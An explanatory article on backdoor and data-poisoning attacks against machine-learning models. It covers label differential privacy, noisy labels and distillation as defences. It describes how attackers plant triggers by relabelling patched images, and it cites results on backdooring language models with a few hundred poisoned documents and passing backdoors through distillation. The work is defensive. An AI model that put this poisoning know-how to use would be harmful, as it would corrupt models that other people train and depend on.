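# Label differential privacy, noisy-label pre-training and distillation as defences against backdoored models

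## Backdoors, private labels and distillation: the background

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a machine-learning model give an output chosen by an attacker when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The model behaves normally on ordinary inputs. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) introduced the idea for neural networks in *BadNets*. One of their models, a classifier of US street signs, lost less than 1% of its accuracy on ordinary images but misclassified a stop sign with a small sticker as a speed-limit sign.

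Many models learn from labelled examples, and an attacker can plant a backdoor by tampering with the labels. One family of defences deliberately makes the labels noisy. A defender can randomise them under a privacy guarantee called label differential privacy, begin training on noisy labels before moving to better ones, or replace the labels with the outputs of other models, which is known as distillation. Label differential privacy was originally developed to protect personal data, and distillation to make models smaller.

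### How an attacker plants a backdoor

The running example adapts one from *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023). A company wants to train an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, including trucks and deer. An attacker puts a small patch in the corner of some of the truck images and changes their labels to "deer". The company then trains on the whole collection as usual.

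Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce its errors on the labelled examples. Thousands of ordinary trucks carry the label "truck", so everything in a patched image except the patch points towards "truck". The patch is the only feature that reliably separates the mislabelled trucks from the others, so the model can cut its errors by treating the patch as strong evidence for "deer". Stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, speeds this up because it gives more weight to examples that the model currently gets wrong (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019, *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*). The finished model still recognises unpatched trucks, but it classifies any truck with the patch as "deer", the attack's target label.

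Two numbers describe the result. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that the model f classifies correctly, and attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images that receive the target label. If T(x) is the image x with the trigger added and y is its true label, then:

clean accuracy = Pr[f(x) = y]

ASR = Pr[f(T(x)) = target label, given that y is not the target label]

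If a model classifies 980 of 1,000 patched test trucks as "deer", the ASR is 98%. Turner and colleagues count every test image outside the target class, as in the formula above. In *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?*, Razmi, Lou and Xiong (2023) count only images from the class under attack, which here means trucks. Success rates from different papers are therefore only roughly comparable. A low ASR is also hard to interpret without the clean accuracy, since a model that guesses at random among ten classes has an ASR of about 10% and is useless. High clean accuracy is no evidence that a model is safe. Gu and colleagues assume that the user tests the model on held-out images and rejects it if it scores badly, so the attacker designs the backdoor to pass that test.

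The truck example is a dirty-label attack, because the planted examples carry wrong labels. Wrong labels can make the attack easier to detect. Turner and colleagues hid 100 poisoned images among 50,000 and used a classifier trained on 1,024 trusted examples to rank all the images by how well they fitted their labels. About 20 of the 300 worst-fitting images were poisoned, and a person could easily see that many of these were mislabelled.

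In a clean-label attack, the attacker leaves the labels correct and puts the patch on real deer. The simple version mostly fails because a model can recognise a deer by its shape and colouring without relying on the patch. Even with 25% poisoning, Turner and colleagues found only one class in which the ASR passed 50%. They made the attack work by altering the images slightly so that the animals were harder to recognise, which made the model rely more on the patch. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its attack taxonomy that clean-label attacks usually need more poisoned examples but assume a more realistic attacker, one with no control over the labelling. These attacks are difficult for any defence that works on labels, because the labels are already correct.

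### Poisoned data, poisoned models and poisoned teachers

A defender's options depend on the stage at which the attacker intervened. If the training data was poisoned, the defender holds the dataset and runs the training but does not know which records are bad. Jha and colleagues give the example of crowd-sourced labelling, where anonymous workers label images for a small fee and a group of them could collude. Text scraped from the web carries a similar risk, and the attacker may need to poison very little of it. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models of every size from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, while 100 were too few. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The defender can still change the labels before training, which makes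 this the most natural setting for label differential privacy.

A ready-made poisoned model is a different problem because the backdoor is already in the weights when the defender downloads the model or receives it from someone paid to train it. Further training does not reliably remove the backdoor. When Gu and colleagues retrained their backdoored US street-sign model to recognise Swedish signs, its accuracy still fell by 25% on average when the trigger was present. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) points out that such models spread through the same sharing platforms, and exploit the same trust, as models that hide malicious code. The defender cannot change the labels used in the original training, so label noise can help only if the defender trains the model further or trains a new one. NIST lists other remedies for this case, including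 inspecting the model for signs of a backdoor, pruning parts of the network and fine-tuning it.

In the third situation, the defender trains a new model on trusted images or prompts but labels them with a teacher model supplied by an attacker. Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* that a student language model can pick up its teacher's backdoor even though the attacker never gives it a malicious answer to copy. A small number of the training prompts in their experiments did contain the trigger. The defender can respond by choosing the inputs carefully, perturbing the teacher's outputs, or combining the outputs of many teachers so that no single one decides a label.

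### Differential privacy and label differential privacy

Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical definition of privacy for people whose data is analysed. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, describe it as a promise that taking part in a study will not affect you, whatever other information is available. The analysis must give nearly the same results whether or not any one person's record is included, which it achieves through deliberate randomness. DP is widely used, and NIST lists the US Census Bureau and large technology companies among the organisations that have deployed it.

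The formal version compares two neighbouring datasets, D and D′, which differ in one record. Ghazi, Golowich and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Learning with Label Differential Privacy*, state it as follows. A randomised training algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The privacy budget is ε, and a smaller ε means more noise and stronger privacy. The term δ adds a small amount of slack to the guarantee. The rest of this section assumes that δ is zero, which is called pure DP.

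Label DP keeps the same inequality but changes the definition of neighbouring datasets, so that D and D′ contain the same inputs and differ only in the label of one example. In the truck case, D might label an image of a patched truck "deer" while D′ labels the same image "truck". Ordinary DP must also cover the cases where that image is missing or replaced by another. Label DP is therefore a weaker guarantee, suited to data in which only the label is sensitive. Ghazi and colleagues give the examples of advertising, where a company already knows which adverts a person saw but the resulting purchase is private, and surveys that ask about income. Because the two definitions protect different things, an ε of 1 under one is not equivalent to an ε of 1 under the other, and Razmi and colleagues decline to compare the numbers directly.

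To apply the inequality to a backdoor, let S be the set of models that call one particular patched truck a deer, and suppose training on D′ produces such a model in 1% of runs. Changing one label can raise that figure to at most 2.7% when ε is 1, because e¹ is about 2.7. When ε is 4, the limit is 55%, which is hardly a restriction. Attackers normally change many labels, and the bound loosens with each one, a property researchers call group privacy.

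### Randomised response

The oldest way to achieve label DP predates the definition. In 1965 the statistician Stanley Warner proposed randomised response as a way of getting honest answers to embarrassing survey questions: each person gives the true answer with a fixed probability and otherwise a random one, so no single answer proves anything about the person who gave it. For a label with K possible classes, Ghazi and colleagues give the probabilities as

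Pr[keep the true label] = e^ε / (e^ε + K − 1)

Pr[switch to one particular other label] = 1 / (e^ε + K − 1).

The first probability is exactly e^ε times the second, so any output label is at most e^ε times as likely under one true label as under another, as label DP requires. A model that learns only from the randomised labels has the same guarantee, however long it trains. Ghazi and colleagues randomise each label once and reuse the result on every pass through the data.

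The share of labels that survives depends heavily on the number of classes.

| Privacy budget ε | Labels kept, 2 classes | Labels kept, 10 classes | Chance of one particular other label, 10 classes | Labels kept, 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 23% | 8.5% | 3% |
| 2 | 88% | 45% | 6.1% | 7% |
| 4 | 98% | 86% | 1.6% | 36% |

The two-class column applies, for instance, to human judgements about which of two chatbot answers is better. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) analyses this use. For CIFAR-10, a privacy budget of 1 replaces more than three-quarters of the labels. Much of that noise may be avoidable, since plain randomised response treats all labels alike, which *BlockRR* (2026) calls a "one-size-fits-all" strategy. Alternatives such as two-stage training and ALIBI are designed to give higher accuracy for the same budget. ALIBI adds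 numerical noise to the labels and then partly corrects for it.

### Teachers, students and soft labels

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, wanted to compress a large model, or a group of models, into one that was cheap to run. Instead of a single class, the student receives a soft label: the teacher's probability for every class. These probabilities carry extra information. In their example, a picture of a BMW has a very small chance of passing for a garbage truck, but a far larger one than of passing for a carrot. To bring out such differences, Hinton and colleagues divide the model's raw class scores by a number T, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities; a higher T gives a more even spread. The student then minimises a weighted sum of two penalties:

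L = w · T² · CE(teacher's soft label, student's output at temperature T) + (1 − w) · CE(true label, student's output at temperature 1)

CE is cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the student's probabilities move away from the label. The factor T² keeps the two terms in proportion when the temperature changes. Hinton and colleagues usually got the best results with much less weight on the true labels, and distillation can also omit them. *Robust Knowledge Distillation Based on Feature Variance Against Backdoored Teacher Model* (2024) notes that true labels reduce the chance of a teacher's errors reaching the student, so a defender who has trustworthy labels has a reason to use them.

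Soft labels can transfer much of what a teacher network has learned. On handwritten digits, a small student network made 146 test errors when it learned from the true labels alone and 74 when it also matched the soft labels of a larger teacher, which itself made 67. In another test, Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they adjusted only the student's bias for that class, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. It had learned about 3s from the probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" for images of other digits. This transfer can help or harm a defender. A clean teacher would probably label a patched truck "truck" and so correct the attacker's label, while a poisoned teacher would label it "deer" and reintroduce the backdoor.

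### Why label noise might break a backdoor

A backdoor is a learned link between a trigger and a label. If the labels on images containing the trigger become unreliable, the model may never learn that link. Razmi and colleagues tested label DP because they expected it to "break the tight association" between trigger and target class. But the random noise also affects correct labels, so the defence works only if the model can still learn the ordinary task from labels that are too noisy for it to learn the backdoor.

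Ordinary rules can be very robust to label noise. *XMix* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 with random label noise at rates of 80% and 90%, which by the paper's formula leave about 28% and 19% of the labels correct. The classifier still reached 96.3% and 95.9% accuracy, with the help of an image model that had already learned, without labels, which pictures resemble one another. Randomised response with a privacy budget of 1 would leave between 19% and 28% of the labels correct.

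A backdoor has far fewer training examples than an ordinary class. Suppose the attacker has planted 100 patched trucks labelled "deer", and the defender applies randomised response with ε = 1. About 23 of them will keep that label, and each of the other nine labels, including "truck", will appear on eight or nine. "Deer" remains the most common label on patched images, by the same ratio as for honest labels, so a model can still learn the link, though it is weaker. With only ten patched trucks, two or three would be expected to keep the label, and another class could easily match that by chance. However, a patch that looks the same in every image is much easier to learn than the many shapes and poses of a deer, so a backdoor may need fewer surviving labels than an ordinary class does.

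## How training on randomised labels works and what it costs

Plain randomised response doesn't use the image, so when it changes a truck's label, the new label is as likely to be "frog" as "automobile", even though the image makes "frog" clearly implausible. Label DP treats the images as public, so the defender can use them to judge which labels are plausible.

Two methods from 2021 exploit this, and researchers later tested both against backdoors. Ghazi and colleagues developed multi-stage training. *Antipodes of Label Differential Privacy* (Malek, Mironov and colleagues, 2021) introduced ALIBI, which uses numerical noise. Both methods combine the protected label with a model's prediction of the class. This raises accuracy and also changes how much influence a single planted label can have.

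### Randomised response with a prior

Suppose that something other than the label, such as a partly trained model, already gives a probability for each class of an image. These probabilities are called the prior. Ghazi and colleagues start with a procedure called RRTop-k, which uses only the k most probable classes:

1. If the true label is among the k classes, keep it with probability e^ε / (e^ε + k − 1). Otherwise switch to one of the other k − 1 classes at random.
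2. If the true label is not among them, pick one of the k classes at random, each with probability 1/k.

This satisfies label DP for every k. A given output has probability e^ε / (e^ε + k − 1), 1/k or 1 / (e^ε + k − 1), depending on the true label. The first is the largest and the last is the smallest. The first is exactly e^ε times the last, so no ratio exceeds the limit of e^ε.

A small k means less noise but a greater risk of excluding the true label. The full method, RRWithPrior, calculates the chance of a correct output for each k and uses the k with the highest:

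w_k = e^ε / (e^ε + k − 1) × (sum of the k largest prior probabilities)

Take four classes with prior probabilities 0.6, 0.3, 0.05 and 0.05, and a privacy budget of 1.

| k | Chance that the true label is among the k classes | Chance of keeping it if so | Chance of a correct output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

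The method chooses k = 2. An image from the first class keeps its label 73% of the time and otherwise receives the second. An image from the third or fourth class is always mislabelled, as the first or second class with equal probability. Plain randomised response, shown in the bottom row, gives a correct label 48% of the time. Using the prior raises this to 66% for the same privacy budget. Choosing k uses none of that budget because the choice depends on the prior and not on the label.

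Ghazi and colleagues prove that no other method with the same budget returns the true label more often, as long as labels really do follow the prior. The argument rests on forced errors. If a method returns "truck" for 70% of real trucks, label DP requires it to return "truck" for at least 70% × e^(−ε) of the images in every other class. Those errors use up probability that could have gone to correct answers. Writing q_y for the chance of returning y when y is true, this gives one constraint for each class:

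q_y + e^(−ε) × (sum of q over all other classes) ≤ 1

Maximising the expected number of correct labels under these constraints is a linear programme, and its best solution lies at a corner of the permitted region. The method at each useful corner gives every class in some set the same chance of being returned correctly, and never returns the other classes. The best set of size k contains the k most probable classes, and choosing it gives RRTop-k.

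When the prior strongly favours one class, the method does not use the true label and always outputs that class. This happens when k = 1 maximises w_k, which is exactly when the most probable class is more than e^ε times as probable as the second. That threshold is about 2.7 for ε = 1 and about 55 for ε = 4.

### Multi-stage training

Most projects have no prior to begin with, so Ghazi and colleagues build one during training. Their method is called LP-MST, for Label Privacy Multi-Stage Training. The two-stage version, LP-2ST, works as follows:

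1. Split the images into two parts without looking at the labels.
2. Randomise the labels in the first part with a uniform prior, which is the same as plain randomised response.
3. Train a model on the first part.
4. Run that model on each image in the second part, and use its class probabilities as the prior for RRWithPrior.
5. Train the final model on both parts with their randomised labels.

Further stages repeat steps 4 and 5 on further parts of the data. The single-stage version, LP-1ST, is plain randomised response under another name.

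The total privacy budget stays at ε however many stages there are, because the procedure uses each true label only once. Changing one person's label affects only one randomisation, and all later steps use the randomised label instead of the true one. The guarantee would hold even if the defender published every intermediate model and all the randomised labels.

Suppose a patched truck labelled "deer" falls in the second part of the data. If the first-stage model has not learned the patch, it will probably give "truck" a high probability. With ε = 1 and a clear enough lead for "truck", RRWithPrior then replaces the planted label with "truck". If the first-stage model has already learned the patch, the same step labels every patched image "deer", including those whose labels plain randomised response would have changed. The second stage can therefore remove a backdoor or reinforce it, depending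 on how well the trigger survives the first stage.

### ALIBI: numerical noise and repeated correction

Malek and colleagues objected that randomised response assigns every image a single definite label, often a wrong one, although neural networks can train well on probabilities. Their method, ALIBI (Additive Laplace with Iterative Bayesian Inference), writes each label as a one-hot vector, with a 1 for the true class and a 0 for every other class. It then adds random noise to every entry once and does not use the true label again.

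The noise comes from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away exponentially on both sides. Changing a label turns one entry from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, a total change of 2, so noise of scale λ = 2/ε is enough for ε-label DP. The noise in each entry has a standard deviation of 2√2/ε, which is about 2.8 when ε is 1 and 0.7 when ε is 4, compared with a signal of 1.

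The noisy vector is no longer a set of probabilities, since its entries can be negative or far above 1. Each time an image comes up in training, ALIBI uses Bayes' rule to combine the vector o with the current model's prediction p:

probability of class c ∝ p(c) × exp(−d_c / λ)

Here d_c is the total distance between the noisy vector and the one-hot vector for class c. The model trains on the resulting soft label. As its predictions improve, ALIBI recalculates the soft labels, which does not weaken the privacy guarantee because it only reprocesses the noisy vector.

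Suppose the prior is again 0.6, 0.3, 0.05 and 0.05, ε = 1, and the true label is the second class. Adding noise to the one-hot vector (0, 1, 0, 0) might give (0.4, 2.1, −1.0, 0.7), whose distances to the four candidates are 4.4, 3.2, 5.2 and 3.8. The formula turns these distances into a soft label of about 0.48, 0.44, 0.03 and 0.05. The first class still has the highest probability, but the second has risen from 30% to 44%.

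The formula also limits how much a label can influence training. The distances d_c for any two classes differ by at most 2, so a single correction can change the odds between them by a factor of at most e^ε. RRWithPrior begins to ignore labels at this same ratio. With ε = 1, a prediction that favours "truck" over "deer" by more than 2.7 to 1 will still favour "truck" after the correction, even if an attacker wrote "deer". But the limit applies to each correction separately, and ALIBI uses the same noisy vector in every pass, so a network that memorises individual images can drift further towards a planted label each time.

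### Accuracy in the first experiments

The first experiments used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes. The next table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10. The last two rows are for full differential privacy, which protects the images as well as the labels. It usually relies on DP-SGD, a training method that limits each example's effect on the weights and adds noise at every step.

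| Method, CIFAR-10 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 3 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised response (LP-1ST) | 60.0% | 82.4% | 89.9% | 92.6% | 94.7% | 95.0% |
| LP-2ST | 63.7% | 86.1% | 92.2% | 93.4% | 94.5% | – |
| ALIBI | 71.0% | 84.2% (ε = 2.1) | – | – | 94.0% | – |
| Full DP, pre-trained on CIFAR-100 | – | 67% | – | 70% | 73% | 80% |
| Full DP, hand-designed image features | – | – | 69.3% | – | – | – |

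Ghazi and colleagues compiled the full-DP rows from earlier work, and Malek and colleagues measured the ALIBI row on a wider network. Label DP lowered accuracy by less than three points at ε = 4, whereas the best full-DP models were more than 20 points less accurate than an ordinary classifier. However, the same ε does not mean the same privacy under the two definitions.

Full DP adds noise to every weight in a network, so it harms large networks more, whereas the noise in randomised labels does not depend on the network's size. Ghazi and colleagues prove a version of this for convex problems, a simpler class than neural networks. With n examples and K classes, the average excess error from training on randomised labels is at most about K/(ε√n), multiplied by constants that do not depend on the number of weights. By this bound, halving ε requires four times as much data for the same error.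 A good prior narrows the K classes to k candidates, which replaces K with k in the bound but adds a penalty for images whose true label is not among the candidates.

With 100 classes, the cost of label DP is much higher:

| Method, CIFAR-100 | ε = 3 | ε = 4 | ε = 5 | ε = 6 | ε = 8 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised response (LP-1ST) | 21.0% | 46.3% | 61.4% | 68.3% | 73.6% | 76.4% |
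| LP-2ST | 28.7% | 50.2% | 63.5% | 70.6% | 74.1% | 76.4% |
| ALIBI | 55.0% | 65.0% | 69.0% | 71.5% | 74.4% | about 79% |

At ε = 3, plain randomised response leaves only 17% of the labels unchanged. LP-2ST trains its first-stage model on half of this data and gets a poor prior, which probably explains why it gains so little at this ε. ALIBI has no separate first stage and can correct its labels throughout training. Its network was about three points more accurate to begin with, but that difference is too small to explain its 26-point lead.

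The ranking is less clear on CIFAR-10 because it differs between papers. *LabelDP-Pro* (Ghazi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports 60.9% accuracy for LP-2ST and 51.3% for ALIBI at ε = 1, which reverses the order in the first table. Plain randomised response reached only 17%, compared with 60% in the 2021 experiments. The amount of label noise was the same, so the difference must come from the network and the training recipe. The 2021 experiments used mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels and helps with noisy data. A defender therefore cannot use a published table to predict the accuracy lost at a given privacy budget without also copying the training recipe.

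### Very small budgets

Methods based on randomised labels work poorly when ε is well below 1. With ten classes and ε = 0.5, more than 84% of the labels are wrong. In the tests by Ghazi, Huang and colleagues, LP-2ST and ALIBI reached about 35% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at that ε. At ε = 0.1 both were at chance, while DP-SGD reached 24.6%, even though it also protects the images. As ε shrinks, the useful signal in a randomised label fades faster than the noise in DP-SGD grows.

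Their own method, LabelDP-Pro, starts from DP-SGD and removes some of its noise. At each step it takes a sample of images and calculates, without using the true labels, how each possible label for each image would change the model's weights. A genuine training update should lie close to some mixture of these changes, so LabelDP-Pro replaces the noisy update with the nearest mixture. On CIFAR-10 it reached 27.0% accuracy at ε = 0.1 and 40.2% at ε = 0.5, a few points above DP-SGD. At ε = 1 it was 16 points behind LP-2ST.

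Small budgets matter to a defender because a guarantee of ε for a group of ten labels requires a budget of ε/10 for each label, a property called group privacy. Ghazi, Huang and colleagues measured how much this degrades models trained on advertising data from Criteo, where one person could contribute up to ten records. They scored models by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. A model trained without privacy scored 0.824. With a budget of 1 for each person, randomised response scored 0.605 and LabelDP-Pro 0.768. An attacker who plants ten labels is in the same position as a person with ten records, so a formal guarantee against that attacker would reduce performance by a similar amount.

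### Better image features and newer methods

Since 2021, most of the improvement has come from training the model before it sees any labels. Self-supervised learning trains a network on images alone, for instance by teaching it to recognise that two altered copies come from the same picture. This uses none of the privacy budget, because label DP treats the images as public. Ghazi and colleagues already used it to obtain priors. They grouped images by their learned features, counted the labels in each group, added a little noise to the counts, and used the result as the prior for every image in the group. This helped a great deal when ε was small but did slightly worse than a uniform prior at ε = 8, because the group counts are only a rough guide to any single image.

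Ghazi, Huang and colleagues trained classifiers on self-supervised features and reached 85.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.05, against 90.9% without privacy. A prior from a model trained on other data also helps. In *Observational Auditing of Label Privacy*, Kalemaj, Melis and colleagues (2026) trained CIFAR-10 models on half of the training images. At ε = 1, accuracy was 60.4% with randomised response and 66.9% with ALIBI. Restricting randomised response to the classes that an outside model predicted were likely raised its accuracy to 87.9%.

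The largest gains come from research on noisy labels in general. Li and colleagues designed XMix for symmetric noise, which gives a share η of the images a label drawn at random from all C classes. Randomised response produces exactly this kind of noise, so a noise rate can be converted into a privacy budget:

ε = ln(1 + C(1 − η)/η)

| Noise rate η | Equivalent ε, CIFAR-10 | XMix accuracy | Equivalent ε, CIFAR-100 | XMix accuracy |
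|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.25 | 96.3% | 3.26 | 75.2% |
| 90% | 0.75 | 95.9% | 2.49 | 68.0% |
| 92% | 0.63 | 93.9% | 2.27 | 64.1% |
| 95% | 0.42 | 92.7% | 1.83 | 31.4% |
| 98% | 0.19 | 56.5% | – | – |

XMix uses the features of its pre-trained image network, DINOv2, to find each image's nearest neighbours. It selects images whose labels are easy for a model to fit, since these labels are more often correct, and then adds neighbours that carry the same label. For the remaining images, it replaces the given label with an average of the model's predictions for their neighbours. These steps use only images and noisy labels, so the result would satisfy label DP if randomised response had produced the noise and nobody used the true labels for tuning.

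By this measure, training with ε = 1 on CIFAR-10 now loses almost no accuracy. The losses in the 2021 tables reflect the training methods of the time more than label DP itself. CIFAR is a favourable case, though, because a pre-trained network produces similar representations for pictures of the same class. Ghazi, Huang and colleagues left self-supervised methods out of their experiments on advertising data because it was unclear how to adapt them. The approach also requires a pre-trained network, and a defender who downloads one has to trust its supplier.

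XMix might also resist some planted labels. If the features don't capture the patch, a patched truck's neighbours would be mostly ordinary trucks, so its "deer" label would look like noise. But if the patch dominates the features, the patched images would be one another's neighbours, and their shared "deer" label would look correct. The accuracy figures above come from tests with random noise and no attacker, so they don't show which would happen.

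Newer work on the randomisation itself has made smaller advances. *BlockRR* deals with datasets in which some classes are much rarer than others. If RRWithPrior uses one prior for the whole dataset, it can drop rare classes, and the model never learns them. BlockRR divides the classes into a majority and a minority group and applies different probabilities within and between the groups, so that rare labels can still appear. On two unbalanced versions of CIFAR-10 with ε up to 3, its overall accuracy matched or exceeded that of RRWithPrior, and its accuracy was more even across classes. From ε = 4 upwards, it was identical to plain randomised response.

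A defender against backdoors may not want this improvement, because dropping an unlikely label is useful when an attacker planted it, even though it is harmful when the label is rare but true. Multi-stage training partly avoids this conflict because it uses a different prior for each image, so it can drop the label "deer" for an image that looks like a truck and keep it for one that looks like a deer.

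Labels can also be numbers, such as prices or incomes. *RPWithPrior* (Liu and Huang, 2026) extends the approach to these labels without first sorting them into bins. The method finds the range that contains most of the values, then replaces each label with a random number from that range, favouring numbers close to the true one.

### What label DP leaves exposed

All these methods leave the inputs unprotected. Ghazi and colleagues warn that this may not give enough privacy in some settings. For example, a hospital that trained on patients' scans under label DP would protect the diagnoses but not the scans.

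The inputs can also reveal the labels. Anyone can see that a CIFAR-10 picture shows a truck, so adding noise to the label cannot keep it secret. Malek and colleagues separate tasks like this, in which the input determines the answer, from predictions such as whether a person will buy a product after seeing an advert. They developed their label DP methods mainly for predictions and used CIFAR only because it is a standard benchmark.

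A model trained with label DP can often still guess the labels of its own training examples. In *Does Label Differential Privacy Prevent Label Inference Attacks?* (2023), Wu, Zhou and colleagues argue that label DP limits an attacker's advantage over the best possible guess from the inputs alone. At ε = 0 that advantage is zero, but the attacker can still guess with 90% accuracy if the inputs allow it. On this view, such guesses are not a failure of label DP, because an attacker could have made them even if no one's label were in the dataset.

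Xue, Ye and colleagues, in *LabelDP Leaks Privacy* (2026), count the leak differently. They consider everything that a person hands over, which includes the true attributes as well as the noisy label. Their measure is the largest ratio between the probabilities of the same report under two different labels:

leakage = e^ε × (largest ratio between the probabilities of the same attributes under two labels)

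Their example is a patient with a fever whose diagnosis is either flu or HIV. A low white blood cell count occurs in 68% of HIV cases and 1% of flu cases, so the count alone multiplies the odds of HIV by 68. With ε = 1, the total leakage is a factor of 185, which corresponds to an effective ε of about 5.2.

The example overstates what an observer would learn because it ignores how common each illness is. If flu were 100 times as common as HIV among these patients, a low count would raise the probability of HIV from 1% to about 40%, which is still a serious disclosure.

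The two accounts differ over whether the attributes are already public. An advertising company that already knows which adverts a person saw learns nothing new from them, so it makes sense to count only what the label adds. But a patient who reports a blood test, believing that label DP protects the diagnosis, has revealed much more than ε indicates. Xue and colleagues propose a stricter definition that also adds noise to the attributes, in proportion to how strongly they reveal the label. When the attributes fully determine the label, as in most image classification, this definition requires the same protection for both, and label DP loses its accuracy advantage.

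### Measuring the leak

ε is an upper limit on the leak, and an audit estimates the actual leak by attacking a trained model. Malek and colleagues gave each of 1,000 training images a random wrong label and trained a model on the full dataset. For each of these images, an attacker tried to tell the planted label from another wrong label, and could decline to guess when the model gave neither a high probability. Under ε-label DP, such guesses can be right at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε) of the time. If the attacker's accuracy is α, the true ε is therefore at least ln(α/(1 − α)). For example, 95% accuracy implies an ε of at least 2.9.

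For ALIBI on CIFAR-10, the attack measured a leak of 2.9 to 4.0 when the stated budget was 8, and 1.0 to 2.2 when it was 2.1. On CIFAR-100, the leak was 3.5 to 4.5 for a budget of 8.1 and 0.6 to 1.0 for a budget of 2. The measured leak was thus about half the budget in most cases, though a better attack might find more.

Kalemaj and colleagues, working at Meta, developed an audit that leaves the training data alone. They train a second model on separate data and use it to invent a plausible label for each image. A coin toss decides whether the attacker sees the invented label or the real one, and the attacker guesses which it is. On simulated data with plain randomised response, the method recovered the true ε closely between 1 and 4. For CIFAR-10 it gave these results:

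| Method | No privacy | ε = 10 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised response (LP-1ST) | 2.13 | 2.02 | 0.43 |
| Randomised response with an outside prior | 2.26 | 1.86 | 0.90 |
| ALIBI | 2.53 | 2.18 | 0.67 |

A budget of 10 barely reduced the measured leak, while a budget of 1 cut it by more than half. The pattern was similar on the Criteo advertising data, where the measured leak for LP-2ST was 1.52 without privacy, 1.46 at ε = 8, 1.24 at ε = 4 and 0.61 at ε = 1. These estimates are low, since the attack measured only about 2 for a model without any privacy, which has no finite ε. Comparing the columns is more informative than reading the values themselves, and suggests that budgets of 8 or 10 do little against this kind of attack.

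The two audits also test different kinds of labels. Kalemaj and colleagues use ordinary labels, most of which a model would predict correctly anyway, while Malek and colleagues use wrong labels, which a model can reproduce only by memorising them. A patched truck labelled "deer" has a wrong label, so the higher ALIBI figures are the better guide for a defender. They show that a model trained with ε = 8 can still memorise single wrong labels, even without a trigger to make them easier to learn.

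### Reading a defender's ε as privacy

Label DP limits how far an observer can improve on a guess made from the inputs. The odds in favour of a particular label can rise by a factor of at most e^ε, which gives the following upper limits:

| Probability of a label from the inputs alone | After ε = 1 | After ε = 2 | After ε = 4 | After ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | 6.9% | 36% | 97% |
| 10% | 23% | 45% | 86% | 99.7% |
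| 50% | 73% | 88% | 98% | 99.97% |

With ε = 8, an observer could go from thinking a diagnosis very unlikely to being almost sure of it. The same ε is also no use against a backdoor in a ten-class problem, because plain randomised response would keep 99.7% of the labels, including nearly all the planted ones. The defender would need an ε of about 1 or 2 to change a large share of the labels, which would also give meaningful privacy.

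When there are many classes, randomised response may disrupt planted labels without keeping users' labels private. With 100 classes and ε = 4, it changes 64% of the labels, which looks like a strong disturbance to an attacker's plan. But suppose an observer can use the inputs to narrow a person's label to two equally likely classes. If the randomised label is one of those two, which happens 36% of the time, the observer can be 98% sure it is correct. Nearly all the changed labels fall in the 98 classes the observer had already ruled out. A company that chose this ε to disrupt planted labels therefore could not honestly tell its users that their labels were private.

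## What label noise can and cannot guarantee against a trigger

The protection label DP guarantees against a backdoor depends on the number of planted labels and on which dataset the poisoned one is compared with.

### The bound for k planted records

*Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) derives a bound that holds for any differentially private training method. The attacker knows the whole training set and the method, including the distribution of the noise, but cannot predict the random draws. A cost function C scores each trained model, with lower scores for models closer to what the attacker wants. Since training is random, the attacker can only try to lower the expected cost, J. For a backdoor, a natural choice of C is the share of triggered test images that the model does not assign to the target label, which makes J equal to 1 minus the expected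 ASR.

The proof takes three steps:

1. Let D be a dataset and D₁ a copy with one record changed. For any number a, differential privacy applies to the set of models whose cost exceeds a, so Pr[C > a on D] ≤ e^ε · Pr[C > a on D₁].
2. The expected value of a cost that is never negative equals the integral of Pr[C > a] over all a from zero upwards. The inequality holds at every a, so it also holds for the integrals: J(D) ≤ e^ε · J(D₁).
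3. Changing k records one at a time repeats the argument k times, which gives J(D_k) ≥ e^(−kε) · J(D).

Under pure DP, the attacker can never reduce the expected cost to zero, and must change at least (ln τ)/ε records to divide it by τ. Since ln 2 is about 0.69, the bound guarantees that the cost falls by no more than half only while k, the number of changed records, is at most 0.69/ε. That limit is 69 records when ε is 0.01, six when ε is 0.1, and none when ε is 1.

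The same argument applied to the attacker's successes shows that k records can multiply the expected ASR by at most e^(kε). If a₀ is the ASR after training on D, the two results together give

ASR ≤ the smaller of e^(kε) · a₀ and 1 − e^(−kε) · (1 − a₀).

The next table shows this limit when a₀ is 1%.

| Planted records k | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01% | 1.1% | 2.7% |
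| 10 | 1.1% | 2.7% | over 99.9% |
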